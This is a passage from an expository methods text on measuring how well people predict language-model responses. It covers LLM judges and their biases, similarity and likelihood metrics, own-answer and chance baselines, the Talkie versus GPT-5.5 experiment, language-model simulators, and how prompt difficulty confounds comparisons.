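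An LLM judge does the same job from a prompt that contains the prediction, the response and a rubric, and its scores depend on the rubric. *Collaborative Theory of Mind* (2026) uses a judge for the reverse task, in which a model predicts what a user will say next. GPT-4o-mini gives each prediction a single score from 0 to 1 for meaning, intent, specific details and tone together. With such a rubric, the loan prediction that begins "I would lend it" could get credit for details and tone, and nobody could tell from a score of 0.5 that it got the advice wrong. It is better to score the verdict first and the reasons only after that.

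The choice of judge also matters. In Balamurali and Cheng's comparison, Llama-3.1-8B agreed with the annotators on only 56.2% of answers, and its judgements were almost uncorrelated with theirs.

### Predicting a model from 1930

Yakura and colleagues used a verdict-first rubric in a preregistered experiment on how people see the past. Many people believe earlier generations were more moral, although surveys over the decades give little support for this. The researchers randomly assigned 121 people to Talkie, a model trained only on English text from before 1930, and 119 people to GPT-5.5. Participants rated how much people today value being kind and honest, and how much people a century ago did. After the session, ratings of today's people relative to people a century ago had risen by 0.87 points on a seven-point scale in the Talkie group and 0.08 points in the GPT-5.5 group.

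Participants' main activity in the session was predicting the model's responses, although accuracy was not the study's primary outcome. They first asked their model two set questions and one of their own. After a practice item, they predicted its responses to four items, which the software drew at random from a pool of 12. Each item was an unfinished sentence, such as "Striking or spanking a child who misbehaves is", and participants had to predict the model's moral verdict and its reason.

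The 12 items came from old opinion surveys, eight from Gallup polls and four from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study. The researchers dropped questions about facts and about events that couldn't be in a pre-1930 model's training data. They also kept moral words such as "wrong" out of the sentences so the verdict had to come from the model. The topics include contraception, capital punishment, euthanasia, abortion and married women's paid work. Talkie and GPT-5.5 give opposite verdicts on 10 of the 12 items.

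For each item, the researchers sampled 25 responses from each model. The reasons almost never repeated, so there was a most common verdict but no most common response. The researchers read the samples and chose one, unedited, as the reference. It had to be coherent and not circular, and they preferred the majority verdict and reasons that a participant might guess. Choosing the reference this way makes the game better, but it probably raised scores, and it leaves the prediction ceiling unknown.

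GPT-5.5 needed extra handling because it often wouldn't take a side. In 94 of 300 initial samples, it commented on the question instead of judging the act, so the researchers restricted it to two possible verdicts. A participant who correctly expected it to avoid taking sides would therefore have lost points for knowing how it behaves. Under the rubric, she would have scored 2:

| Score | Prediction |
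|---|---|
| 5 | Same side as the reference, with essentially the same reason |
| 4 | Same side, with a closely related reason |
| 3 | Same side, with a different reason or none |
| 2 | Relevant, but takes no side |
| 1 | Opposite side |
| 0 | Doesn't answer the moral question |

The prediction "I would lend it" scores 1 on this rubric, no matter how many words it shares with the response. "No, because the first 200 dollars are still unpaid" would score 4 or 5. The rubric is designed for responses that give one reason, so a response that gives several would need another rule for how many the participant has to name.

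Participants could make up to three attempts per item, with feedback and a score after each, and only their best attempt counted. They retried 77% of the items in the Talkie group and 69% in the GPT-5.5 group. Counting only the best attempt makes high scores much easier to get. Someone who knows nothing about the model can pick the wrong side and score 1, then switch sides and score at least 3. So in practice, anyone who pays attention to the feedback scores between about 3 and 5.

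The average was 4.43 for GPT-5.5 and 4.27 for Talkie. The difference of 0.17 points (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.29) is statistically significant but small. Over four items it adds up to 0.68 points, which is about what the Talkie group would lose on average if two out of three people gave a closely related reason instead of the same one on a single item.

### What the agreement figures cover

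GPT-5.4-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored the predictions. It received one prediction and one reference at a time and returned a score and a verdict category. Participants' answers could be at most five words longer than the reference, which limited any advantage from writing more.

Before the study, three people tested the rubric on 60 predictions. All three gave the same score to 58% of them, and their scores were never more than one point apart. Krippendorff's α, a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, was .872, where 1 is perfect agreement. α can be this high even when only 58% of the scores match exactly, because it can treat a 4 and a 5 as nearly in agreement. Adding six written rules raised exact agreement on the disputed predictions to 73%.

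These figures show that people can apply the rubric consistently, but not how well GPT-5.4-mini applies it, since they measure agreement among the three people. The 60 predictions were also simulated, using five invented participant strategies. If those strategies produced many very good and very bad predictions, agreement would have been easier to reach than on real predictions, most of which probably fell in a narrower range. Telling a 4 from a 5 is the hard part of the task, and the difference between the groups may well depend on it.

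### Three measures applied to the same predictions

Yakura and colleagues also scored the predictions by cosine similarity and by likelihood, taking each participant's best attempt on each measure:

| Measure | GPT-5.5 group | Talkie group | Group ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rubric (0 to 5) | 4.43 | 4.27 | GPT-5.5 |
| Cosine, participant's words only | 0.531 | 0.458 | GPT-5.5 |
| Cosine, whole sentence | 0.825 | 0.809 | GPT-5.5 |
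| NLL under the 1930 base model (lower is better) | 4.103 | 3.631 | Talkie |

The two rows for cosine show how much a shared opening can distort the measure. When the researchers left the unfinished sentence in both texts, the average rose above 0.8 in both groups, and the gap between the groups shrank from 0.073 to 0.016. Most of that similarity came from words the participants hadn't written. The same would happen if a study of the loan question embedded the prompt with each prediction.

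On participants' own words, the gap in cosine was almost one standard deviation, compared with about a third of one on the rubric. Cosine may be more sensitive, or the larger gap may reflect style. Participants and GPT-5.5 both write in modern English, while one of Talkie's reasons was that racial differences are "hostile to harmony in marriage". Unlike the judge, an embedding model has no instructions to ignore period style.

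The Talkie group did better on likelihood because the researchers scored both groups' predictions under the same model, Talkie's base version. Yakura and colleagues say that this is not a symmetric test of how well people predicted their assigned model. Participants in the GPT-5.5 group were supposed to write what GPT-5.5 would say, which is often unlikely under a model of pre-1930 text. The published differences imply that GPT-5.5's own reference responses scored about 4.0, so even someone who predicted them word for word would have done worse than the Talkie group's average of 3.63. The measure shows which group's writing was more like text from before 1930. To compare how well people predicted the two models, researchers would need to calculate each prediction's likelihood under the model the participant was trying to predict.

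The rubric score correlated at .547 with cosine and −.112 with NLL; the negative sign is expected because lower NLL is better. Predictions with a high cosine tended to do well on the rubric, with many exceptions, but likelihood was almost unrelated to the rubric score.

Some published examples show how this happens. Talkie's reference called spanking "justifiable, because it prevents him from doing worse". One participant predicted the opposite verdict, "not a good practice", and got a cosine of 0.248. Another correctly predicted that Talkie would disapprove of interracial marriage, and also gave a racial reason, but got only 0.275. Under the rubric, the spanking prediction would score 1 and the marriage prediction at least 3.

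Likelihood did worse on this pair. The wrong prediction about spanking was rated more likely (NLL 2.575) than the right one about marriage (NLL 7.284), probably in part because the participant had typed "is" again after a sentence that already ended with it. Yakura and colleagues picked these examples by a fixed rule that combined cosine and likelihood. The spanking prediction was their example from the middle of the range, and the marriage prediction was from near the bottom.

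### Why the result doesn't make GPT-5.5 inherently easier to predict

Random assignment makes it unlikely that the GPT-5.5 group had better predictors. The rubric result therefore suggests that GPT-5.5 was slightly easier to predict with these items, references and rules. It doesn't show that GPT-5.5 is more predictable in general.

One reason for caution is that the items are contested moral questions on which the two models mostly disagree, and a participant in 2026 is more likely to share GPT-5.5's views than Talkie's. Someone in the GPT-5.5 group could therefore do well by giving their own opinion. On questions about arithmetic or cooking, the gap might disappear or reverse. Yakura and colleagues warn against treating performance on these 12 items as an estimate of performance on topics in general.

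The references also differ in ways unrelated to what people know. The researchers prevented GPT-5.5 from taking a neutral position, which removed a type of response that made up almost a third of its initial samples. Its remaining samples agreed on one verdict word for each item. But Talkie's samples were split on euthanasia and physical discipline, so even someone who understood Talkie perfectly could have predicted the wrong side.

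Familiarity could also explain some of the gap. Many participants will have used a modern chatbot, and none grew up reading newspapers from the 1920s. The models also differ in size and how well they write. For a closer comparison, Yakura and colleagues suggest using a second model from the Talkie release, which has the same architecture and training budget as the first but was trained on modern web text. That would remove the differences in size and training budget, though participants would still find the modern model's opinions more familiar.

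### How far to trust an LLM judge

Researchers often support an LLM judge by reporting how often it agrees with people. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges on three collections of human-labelled comparisons and found that this figure makes them look much better than they are. They recommend Cohen's kappa, whose formula is:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

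Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance. Suppose human raters accept 90 of 100 predictions and the judge accepts all 100. They agree on 90%, but a judge that accepts every prediction would agree that often without reading them, so *p*ₑ is also 0.90 and κ is 0. The risk that raw agreement makes a poor judge look good is high in prediction studies where most participants score well.

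In one of the three collections, judges chose the better of two chatbot responses. All 21 judges had agreement rates between 79% and 85%, but their kappas were only 0.38 to 0.51. GPT-5.4-mini, the judge in the Talkie study, had the lowest kappa on this task, 0.376, but reached 0.798 on another collection. Neither task resembles scoring a short prediction against a rubric, so we can't infer the accuracy of the Talkie scores from these figures. But they show that a judge's performance on one task is a poor predictor of its performance on another.

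A judge can also be consistent and wrong. Qwen 3 8B gave almost identical judgements when Norman and colleagues repeated the test, yet it strongly favoured responses shown in one position. Running a judge twice or comparing it with other models, which can share its mistakes, is therefore no substitute for comparing it with people.

Judges can also favour their own writing. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested this on tasks where a program can check whether a response meets each requirement. Some judges were over 50% more likely to wrongly pass a response if they had written it themselves. Using a panel of judges reduced the bias but didn't remove it. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), hiding the writer's identity removed only about 8% of the bias on medical questions. However, *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*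 (2026) found no sign in its data that judges prefer models from their own family.

In a prediction study, the judge grades text that people wrote, so self-preference matters less, though it could still reward participants who secretly pasted in a chatbot's answer. In the Talkie study, the judge, GPT-5.4-mini, also comes from the same developer as GPT-5.5. If GPT-5.5's reasons are more like the judge's own writing, the judge may give credit for looser paraphrases of them. This is speculation, but comparing the judge's scores with human ratings in each group would test it.

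The evidence on length is more encouraging. Norman and colleagues found almost no preference for longer responses in any of their 21 judges, though they used only one kind of rubric. *Judging the Judges* (2026) found that length bias differs between model families, so a correction that works for one company's judge may fail for another's.

### Testing a measure before using it

The most important test is to compare the measure with human ratings of real predictions from a pilot study. At least two people should rate each prediction without knowing the participant's group or the automatic score. Researchers should first check how well the raters agree with each other, because if the raters are mostly guessing, a judge's agreement with them is little evidence that the judge is accurate. The sample should be fairly large and include enough bad predictions to show whether the measure can detect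 them. If a judge agrees with people on 90% of 60 predictions, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points, and with 200 predictions it is about 4.

Researchers should check how well an LLM judge agrees with human judges on the verdict and on the reasons separately. *AppellateGen* (2026), a study of computer-written legal judgments, compared its LLM judge with four legal experts on 50 cases. The correlation was 0.77 for the consistency of the verdict but 0.45 for the consistency of the facts. A single figure for overall agreement would not have shown this difference.

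Known-bad predictions are a cheaper test, and researchers can run it before recruiting anyone. Frias's design is a good model because it varies the verdict and the wording independently. For the loan response, four invented predictions would do:

| Prediction | Advice | Word overlap (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| "I would hold off. Your friend has not repaid the first 200 dollars, so a further loan might hurt the friendship." | Right | 0.81 |
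| "I would lend it. Your friend has not repaid the first 200 dollars, but a second loan could save the friendship." | Wrong | 0.81 |
| "No, because the first 200 dollars are still unpaid." | Right | 0.27 |
| "Yes, because the first 200 dollars will come back." | Wrong | 0.27 |

A usable measure has to put both right predictions above both wrong ones. Word overlap fails because it can't separate right from wrong in either pair. A researcher would need a set like this for every prompt, and someone other than the measure's designer should write some of them. Frias tried to repair cosine similarity by correcting for word overlap. The repaired version got 75% right on his own examples but only 53% on a separately written set.

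The test set should also contain vague predictions ("it will depend on the situation"), predictions that only repeat the prompt, and predictions that give the right advice for the wrong reason. These help identify measures that would pass the tests in the table above but still give high scores to predictions that say very little.

To test whether length and style affect a score, researchers can take a prediction that people have already rated and rewrite it without changing its content. They might double its length, add spelling mistakes, put it in old-fashioned English or format it as bullet points. The score should stay about the same. If one group contains more people who write in a second language, a measure that gives lower scores for spelling mistakes will make that group look worse at predicting the model.

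Finally, researchers who compare groups should check whether the measure is biased toward one of them. They can subtract the human rating from the judge's score for each prediction and compare the groups' averages. In the Talkie study, a bias of 0.1 points toward the GPT-5.5 group would account for more than half of the 0.17-point difference between groups. Detecting a bias that small takes many ratings. If the differences between judge and human have a standard deviation of 0.6 points, 200 rated predictions per group would give a standard error of 0.06 for the difference between the groups' averages, so even a bias of 0.12 would be barely detectable.

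## Ruling out good guesses that need no knowledge of the model

Even an accurate similarity score shows only how close a prediction came, not how the participant arrived at it. The participant in the loan trial, for example, may simply have given her own advice. To find out how well such shortcuts score, researchers compute baselines, which are the scores the shortcuts would get on the same prompts, with the same reference responses and scoring rule.

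### From 70% to 5 points

In an invented study, 50 participants predict one model's responses to 20 prompts about lending money to friends and relatives. The model advises against the loan on 10 prompts, recommends it on conditions on 6, and takes no side on 4. Participants also say what advice they would give themselves. Of their 1,000 predictions, 700 name the right kind of advice. The table shows how well other texts would have done if someone had submitted them as predictions:

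| Submitted as the prediction | Right | Participants' lead |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' actual predictions | 70% | |
| A random choice among the three answers | 33% | 37 points |
| The model's response to another of the 20 prompts | 35% | 35 points |
| "Advises against the loan" every time | 50% | 20 points |
| The participant's own advice | 65% | 5 points |
| Another model's response to the same prompt | 75% | −5 points |

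Part of the 37-point lead over chance could come from knowing only that the model usually says no, since someone who knows that can be right half the time. The own-answer baseline is harder to beat. Participants repeated their own advice in 860 of the 1,000 predictions. In the other 140, departing from their own advice turned 80 misses into hits, turned 30 hits into misses, and replaced one wrong answer with another 30 times. Their lead over this baseline is therefore (80 − 30)/1,000, or 5 points. The normalised score also shrinks if this baseline replaces chance in its formula.

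The 5 points may understate what participants know, because a person can know a model well and also agree with it. When someone's own answer matches the model's, knowing the model can't improve their prediction. Prompts are more informative when people's own advice often differs from the model's, so it's worth running a pilot to find some. The baseline can also differ between groups, as it probably did in Yakura and colleagues' experiment, so a fair comparison would use each group's gain over its own answers.

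The table has no row for predicting the correct answer because advice about a loan has no correct answer. Some questions do, such as how much a friend still owes after repaying 75 of 200 dollars. If a model gets 80% of such questions right, anyone who can do the arithmetic will score 80% by always predicting the correct answer. A participant who scores 78% has done worse than this strategy, which requires no knowledge of the model. On hard questions, this baseline can be well above the own-answer baseline, since participants will often get the answer wrong themselves.

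### Knowing chatbots in general

The last row of the table tests whether participants know this model or just how chatbots tend to respond. Different models often respond alike. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) collected responses to 100 open-ended prompts and found that the average cosine similarity between two different models' responses ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. When asked to describe a line of iPhone cases, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our".

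Those similarities are less striking against a stricter baseline. Jiang and colleagues give 0.1 to 0.2 as the range for responses to unrelated prompts, though only as a reference for the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) object in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that any two texts on the same topic would score higher than that. For their baseline, they used pairs of responses that answer the same prompt with different ideas, such as one that calls time a river and another that calls it a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20 to 32% exceeded 0.8. The original pairs still exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so models do converge, but less than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests.

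A prediction study that uses cosine similarity has the same problem. The model's response to a different prompt is meant to show how much credit a prediction gets for generic assistant phrasing, but if that prompt is about an unrelated topic, almost every prediction will score higher. Schaeffer and colleagues found that responses to different prompts had a similarity of 0.111 when they came from the same model and 0.109 when they came from different models, so a shared style adds almost nothing when the topics differ. For the loan question, the model's response to another question about money and friendship would be a better comparison, and a response to the loan question itself that gives different advice would be better still.

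Similarities between models are easier to see when someone labels the content of their responses. Schaeffer and colleagues collected 750 responses from 15 models to "Write a metaphor about time", and 80.5% used a river. A participant who predicted "a river" would be right about four times out of five without knowing which model she was predicting.

Models also make the same mistakes as each other, so a participant may correctly predict a model's error without knowing anything specific to that model. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models answered a multiple-choice question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong. When more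 accurate models were wrong, they agreed more often. If participants predict that a model will choose a tempting wrong answer, the researcher should check whether other models choose it too.

### Evidence that people project their own views

The own-answer baseline shows what people would score if they projected their views onto the model, but not whether they actually do so. He, Shorrer and Xia (2025), in *Human Misperception of Generative-AI Alignment*, tested this with 300 people in the United States. Participants first made nine choices with small amounts of real money at stake, such as how much of 100 tokens to give to a stranger. Then they predicted the average choice of an AI chatbot that had to decide on a user's behalf. They saw the chatbot's exact instructions and earned 10 cents for each prediction within 10% of the truth. The chatbot was GPT-4o, although participants weren't told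 which model it was. These are the averages for four of the problems:

| Problem | People's own choice | Prediction for the chatbot | GPT-4o's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens given away, out of 100 | 27 | 32 | 49 |
| Tokens bet, out of 100, on a 35% chance of tripling them | 32 | 36 | 12 |
| Cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma | 57% | 51% | 10% |
| Guess at two-thirds of the average guess, from 0 to 100 | 51 | 49 | 24 |

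In all nine problems, the average prediction was much closer to what people chose than to what GPT-4o chose. He and colleagues measure this on a scale where 0 means that the average prediction equals the average human choice and 1 means that it equals the chatbot's. The results ranged from 0.08 to 0.20. The scale ignores direction, so it makes participants' predictions look better than they were in the betting problem, where they expected the chatbot to bet more than people do but it bet far less.

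People also differed from each other in line with their own choices. For each problem, the researchers fitted a straight line:

prediction = α + ρ × own choice

The slope ρ is 0 if people's predictions don't vary with their own choices. It ranged from 0.15 to 0.49. In the giving problem it was 0.35, so someone who gave 10 tokens more than another participant typically predicted that the chatbot would give 3.5 tokens more. Everyone was predicting the same chatbot, so these differences can't come from anything it did. He et al. found no evidence that people with more experience of such tools projected less or predicted better.

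Psychologists call the same tendency in judgements about other people the false consensus effect. The usual test, as *Cross-Cultural Examination of the False Consensus Effect* describes it, compares how common a choice seems to people who made it and to people who didn't. In that study, among both Koreans and European Americans, those who had chosen an option expected more of their peers to choose it than those who had rejected it did. A researcher can run this test on the loan question by comparing the predictions of participants who would advise against the loan with those of participants who would lend. If, hypothetically, 85% of the first group and 50% of the second predict "no", the 35-point gap reflects a difference between the participants, not the model.

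He and colleagues later had 300 new participants predict other people's choices. The slopes for the chatbot were on average 0.87 times as large as those for people, so participants projected onto the chatbot about as much as onto each other. The average predictions were much more accurate for people, presumably because an average human choice is a good guide to what humans do. Projection may be reasonable for someone who knows nothing about a chatbot, since she may have no better evidence than her own answer. But her score then depends on how closely her answers match the model's.

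### When to ask for participants' own answers

All of He and colleagues' participants made their own choices first, which could have anchored their predictions. To check, the researchers added a tenth problem that participants hadn't faced themselves, about giving away part of 200 tokens. People who had given more out of 100 tokens also predicted more giving in this problem, with a slope of 0.85, or about 0.42 after adjusting for the doubled sum. The amounts they had bet in the two gambling problems did very little to explain these predictions. Participants therefore weren't just repeating remembered numbers, but they had spent several minutes thinking about their own generosity before predicting the chatbot's. Measuring how much that mattered would require a group that predicted first.

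Both orders have risks. If the participant in the loan trial gives her own advice first, she may copy it into her prediction, or avoid it because she assumes the two answers should differ. If she predicts first, her prediction may influence her own advice. The worst time to ask for her advice is after she has seen the model's response, because a persuasive response can change her mind, which raises the own-answer baseline and hides whatever she knew about the model.

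A good solution is to randomly assign half the participants to give their own answers first and half to predict the model's responses first, and to lock both the answers and the predictions before showing any response. Collecting all of a participant's answers in one block and all their predictions in another makes it harder to copy from memory. If predictions match participants' own answers much more often in one order than in the other, the researcher should report the two groups separately.

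The advice used for comparison can also come from a separate group of people who never predict the model's responses, so that giving advice can't influence anyone's predictions. Suppose that 60% of this group advise against the loan, 30% would lend on conditions and 10% take no side, while the model's responses split 70%, 20% and 10% across the same three positions. A randomly chosen person's advice then matches a randomly chosen response with probability 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.49. Always submitting the group's most popular advice scores 0.70, which is the prediction ceiling for this prompt. A participant who asks herself what most people would say can therefore do as well as an expert on the model. The separate group can't show whether a particular participant projected her own view, so it is best used alongside participants' own answers.

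### The design that later studies copied

Many of these controls come from a 2020 study in which Hase and Bansal tested whether five types of explanation helped people predict the outputs of small neural networks. Some of the networks classified excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative, and others used personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year.

Their forward test had four phases. Participants first studied 16 examples with the true label and the model's output, but no explanations. They then predicted the model's output for 16 or 32 new inputs, without being able to look back at the examples. Next they studied the same 16 examples with explanations, and finally they predicted the model's outputs for the same new inputs again. The first round of predictions was the baseline. Only the studied examples came with explanations, so the explanations could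 not reveal the model's outputs for the new inputs.

In the counterfactual test, participants also saw the original input's true label. They predicted the output for each edited input twice, first without explanations and then with an explanation of the original output. They had to predict every time, so methods whose explanations apply to only a few inputs gained no advantage.

Participants in Hase and Bansal's study could have predicted the networks' outputs more than 80% of the time by always guessing the true label, because the networks were right that often. Hase and Bansal removed this shortcut by choosing test inputs so that the model was right on half of the inputs with each label. Always guessing the true label then scored 50%. They also balanced the counterfactual test so that half of the edits changed the model's output, which meant that repeating the original output scored 50%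 too.

The participants were 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. After the researchers excluded three people and tested ten others a second time, they had 2,166 predictions from 39 tests. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, after participants saw explanations. The first two columns group the same predictions by type of data and the last two by type of test:

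| Explanation | Film reviews | Income data | Forward | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before explanations | 62.7% | 70.7% | 69.7% | 63.1% |
| LIME (weights for the most important features) | +1.0 | **+11.3** | +5.7 | +5.3 |
| Anchor (a rule that usually fixes the output) | +1.7 | +5.0 | +0.9 | +5.7 |
| Prototype (the most similar known case) | +3.7 | +1.7 | −2.6 | **+9.5** |
| Decision boundary (edits that flip the output) | −1.9 | +5.3 | −0.9 | +2.5 |
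| Composite (all four combined) | +3.8 | +0.3 | −2.1 | +7.4 |

Only the two changes in bold are statistically significant, and both estimates are imprecise. For example, the 95% interval for LIME on income data runs from about 2 to 20 points. We would expect one of the 20 comparisons to reach significance by chance alone, so these two results are modest evidence that the methods help.

Without the baseline phase, a reader would have seen accuracies of 60 to 80% and might have credited the explanations. Hase and Bansal attribute any improvement to the explanations, but participants had also studied the examples a second time and practised on the same inputs. No group took the test twice without explanations, so the design cannot separate these effects. The effect of practice was probably small, though, because several methods produced almost no change.

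Balancing also has a drawback, because accuracy on a test where the model is wrong half the time doesn't measure how well people would predict it in ordinary use. Suppose participants predict 80% of the network's correct outputs and 45% of its errors. They would score 62.5% on the balanced test, but 0.81 × 80 + 0.19 × 45 ≈ 73% on ordinary film reviews, where the network was right 81% of the time. Researchers should report accuracy separately for the model's correct and incorrect outputs, so that readers can work out both figures.

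Later studies have kept much of this design, especially the comparison with a condition without explanations. The biggest change is the use of models instead of people to make the predictions. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) trains one model on a classifier's outputs with explanations and another on the outputs alone, and uses the difference in their accuracy to estimate how useful the explanations would be to people.

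### Language models as stand-in participants

A language model can make thousands of predictions in the time it takes to recruit one person. *ConSim* (2025) describes a typical method. A language model, called the simulator, reads a description of a classification task, some examples of a classifier's outputs and perhaps an explanation, then predicts the classifier's outputs for new texts. The paper says these simulators don't replace studies with people, but cites evidence that the two tend to lead to similar conclusions.

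Poché and colleagues repeated and extended this work in 2026. They tested four simulators on six collections of texts with three types of explanation (key concepts, word weights and written reasons), and found evidence that simulators mostly solve the task themselves. As in Hase and Bansal's study, the classifier was wrong on half of the texts, so always giving the correct label would score 0.5 on average. Simulators given only the task and the class names reached 0.7 on several collections. To score that high, a simulator has to give the same wrong label as the classifier on at least 40% of the classifier's errors, since 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7. Shared mistakes like those found in the legal questions would produce this result even if the simulator knew nothing about the particular classifier.

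Explanations had little effect on the simulators' predictions. For three of the four simulators, concept explanations generally raised scores by only one to three percentage points, and other types of explanation raised them less. The fourth, Llama-3.1-8B, scored lower with most explanations than without them. Averaged over simulators and collections, predictions made from different prompts agreed 77 to 90% of the time, even though some prompts included examples and explanations and others had neither.

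The clearest case was IMDB, a collection of film reviews. Given only the class names, every simulator identified a review's true sentiment more than 90% of the time but matched the classifier only 45 to 53% of the time, about chance. They were judging the sentiment of the reviews instead of predicting the classifier's output. Telling them to reproduce that output, even where they disagreed with it, generally lowered their scores.

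*ConSim* had tried to block this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class_0", so that a simulator would need the examples and explanations to learn what each label meant. Poché and colleagues showed that this creates another shortcut. They added a fake explanation that only named the predicted class, for example by linking "Class_0" to "surgeon". It contained no information about how the classifier works, yet it led to higher scores than every real method, with an average 0.138 above that with no explanation. When the class names were visible, it added only 0.002.

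Poché and colleagues recommend including this fake explanation as a baseline whenever class names are hidden, and using more texts that the classifier gets wrong. They also recommend several simulators, enough repeated runs for stable estimates, and unfamiliar or difficult tasks that a simulator can't solve from its training. Explanations helped most clearly on a collection with easily confused emotions, such as anger and annoyance, which fits the advice to use difficult tasks. The researchers note that their results don't prove that simulators ignore explanations. They tested only fairly small models, with up to 15 billion parameters and no step-by-step reasoning, so larger ones may behave differently.

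These results make it risky to replace human participants with a language model. An explanation that adds one point to a simulator's score might help people much more, because they may not already know the task. It might also help them less, if they don't notice the clue that gives the label away. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* justifies its simulators by a correlation between their scores and people's ratings of how useful explanations are. That isn't enough, because Hase and Bansal found no evidence that such ratings track how well people predict. Researchers would need to show that explanations that help the simulator also help people on the same items. Until then, simulators are most useful in pilot studies, where researchers can use them to check cheaply whether a set of prompts is predictable without any knowledge of the model.

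A simulator's score is also a poor benchmark for people. If a simulator predicts 75% of a chatbot's responses and people predict 70%, the simulator may be ahead only because it would give similar responses itself, as in the last row of the invented table. Even a second response from the target model can be a poor prediction of its first. For the loan question, the two match only a little over half the time, while a person who always predicts "no" is right 70% of the time. If people beat the simulator, they have probably used something that another model's response doesn't provide, so the result is worth investigating.

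## Controlling for the difficulty of the prompts

Some responses are much harder to predict than others, even for the same participants and model. In Hong and Roth's study, accuracy was 82% on one type of question and 36% on another. If two groups get different mixtures of such questions, their scores can differ widely even if both groups know the model equally well.

### Hard to answer or hard to predict

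A prompt can be hard for the model to answer, hard for the participant to answer, or hard to predict, and these often come apart. In a prediction study, prompt difficulty means only how hard the model's response is to predict. The prompts in this table are invented, and the entries describe an imagined model that is good at arithmetic but often miscounts letters:

| Prompt | For the model to answer | For the participant to answer | To predict |
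|---|---|---|---|
| "What is 4,387 × 2,916?" | Easy | Hard | Easy with a calculator |
| "Suggest a name for my goldfish." | Easy | Easy | Hard |
| "Which horse will win the Grand National in ten years?" | Impossible | Impossible | Easy |
| "How many times does the letter e appear in this message?" | Hard | Easy | Hard |

A participant who trusts the model's arithmetic only needs a calculator to predict 12,792,492. Naming a goldfish is easy, but predicting the name is hard because hundreds would do and the model may pick a different one each time. Nobody knows who will win a race in ten years, so the model will almost certainly respond that it can't know. The letter count is hard to predict because even a participant who knows that the model miscounts can't tell which of several wrong numbers it will give.

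Researchers often have data on how hard questions are for people, such as exam results, but these may be a poor measure of how hard the same questions are for a model. Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2023), in *On the Perception of Difficulty*, noted that researchers had mostly estimated difficulty for people and for AI systems separately, and had not adequately examined how the two differ. Later comparisons found a fairly weak relationship. *LEVANTE-bench* (2026) compared children with models that process images and text, and found mostly small correlations between the questions each found hard within a task. The children did relatively better than the models on addition and relatively worse on fractions. *Orthographic Constraint Satisfaction and Human Difficulty Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) used results from 10,000 human solvers for each word puzzle. The correlation between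 how hard a puzzle was for people and how often a model missed the answer was about 0.3 for four Qwen models and 0.42 for Claude Haiku.

*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), an analysis of many studies in which language models graded short answers, found no reliable link between how much human graders disagreed on an item and how badly models graded it.

A model's accuracy is also a poor guide to how predictable it is. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* found that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were right 75.9% of the time on yes/no questions that require several facts, and inferences from their explanations matched their answers to related questions 79.8% of the time. The models were less accurate but more predictable when they had to pick which of two replies people had preferred. They were right 66.7% of the time, and 89.0% of the inferences matched. However, the two match rates aren't directly comparable,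 because people made the inferences for the yes/no questions and GPT-4 made them for the preference task. The paper speculates that predictability depends on how complex the model's decision process is, which accuracy doesn't measure.

### A false difference of 24 points

Suppose, in an invented study, that people correctly predict 80% of responses to easy prompts and 40% of responses to hard ones, and that this is true of two different models. The researcher happens to test model A mostly with easy prompts and model B mostly with hard ones:

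| | Easy prompts predicted | Hard prompts predicted | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 64 of 80 | 8 of 20 | 72% |
| Model B | 16 of 20 | 32 of 80 | 48% |

Model A looks 24 points easier to predict, although people predict both models equally well on each kind of prompt. Recruiting more participants would only give a more precise estimate of this false difference. The mix of prompts can even reverse a real difference. If people were 5 points better at predicting model B than model A on both kinds of prompt, model B's overall score would be 53%, still 19 points behind model A's.

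Researchers could easily create this imbalance by accident if they took the prompts from real conversations with each model, since people may use one chatbot for homework and another for personal advice. It could also happen if participants wrote their own prompts, because experienced users might choose more demanding ones.

### Measuring prompt difficulty

Researchers can estimate part of a prompt's difficulty before recruiting anyone, by sampling the model's responses and sorting them into kinds. If *p*ₖ is the share of responses of kind *k*, the entropy in bits is:

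*H* = −Σₖ *p*ₖ log₂ *p*ₖ

In the invented batch of 20 responses to the loan question, 14 advise against lending, 4 advise lending on conditions and 2 take no side. The entropy is 0.7 × 0.515 + 0.2 × 2.322 + 0.1 × 3.322 ≈ 1.16 bits. It would be 0 if all 20 gave the same advice, and about 1.58 if the three kinds were equally common.

The result depends heavily on what counts as a kind. The 20 responses probably all differ in wording, and if each wording counts as its own kind, the entropy is log₂ 20 ≈ 4.32 bits, the maximum for 20 samples. Most prompts with long responses would reach that maximum. *Empirical evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models for Science* (2023) gives the example of a model that could write either "Japan's capital is Tokyo" or "Tokyo is Japan's capital". The entropy over wordings can be high, but the entropy over meanings is zero,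 and a participant who predicts Tokyo will be right whichever sentence the model writes.

*Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, which is entropy calculated over the meanings of responses. The method samples several responses, groups those that entail each other, adds up the probabilities within each group, and computes the entropy of the groups. This avoids mixing doubt about what to say with doubt about how to phrase it, a problem that *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes in measures of uncertainty about individual tokens.

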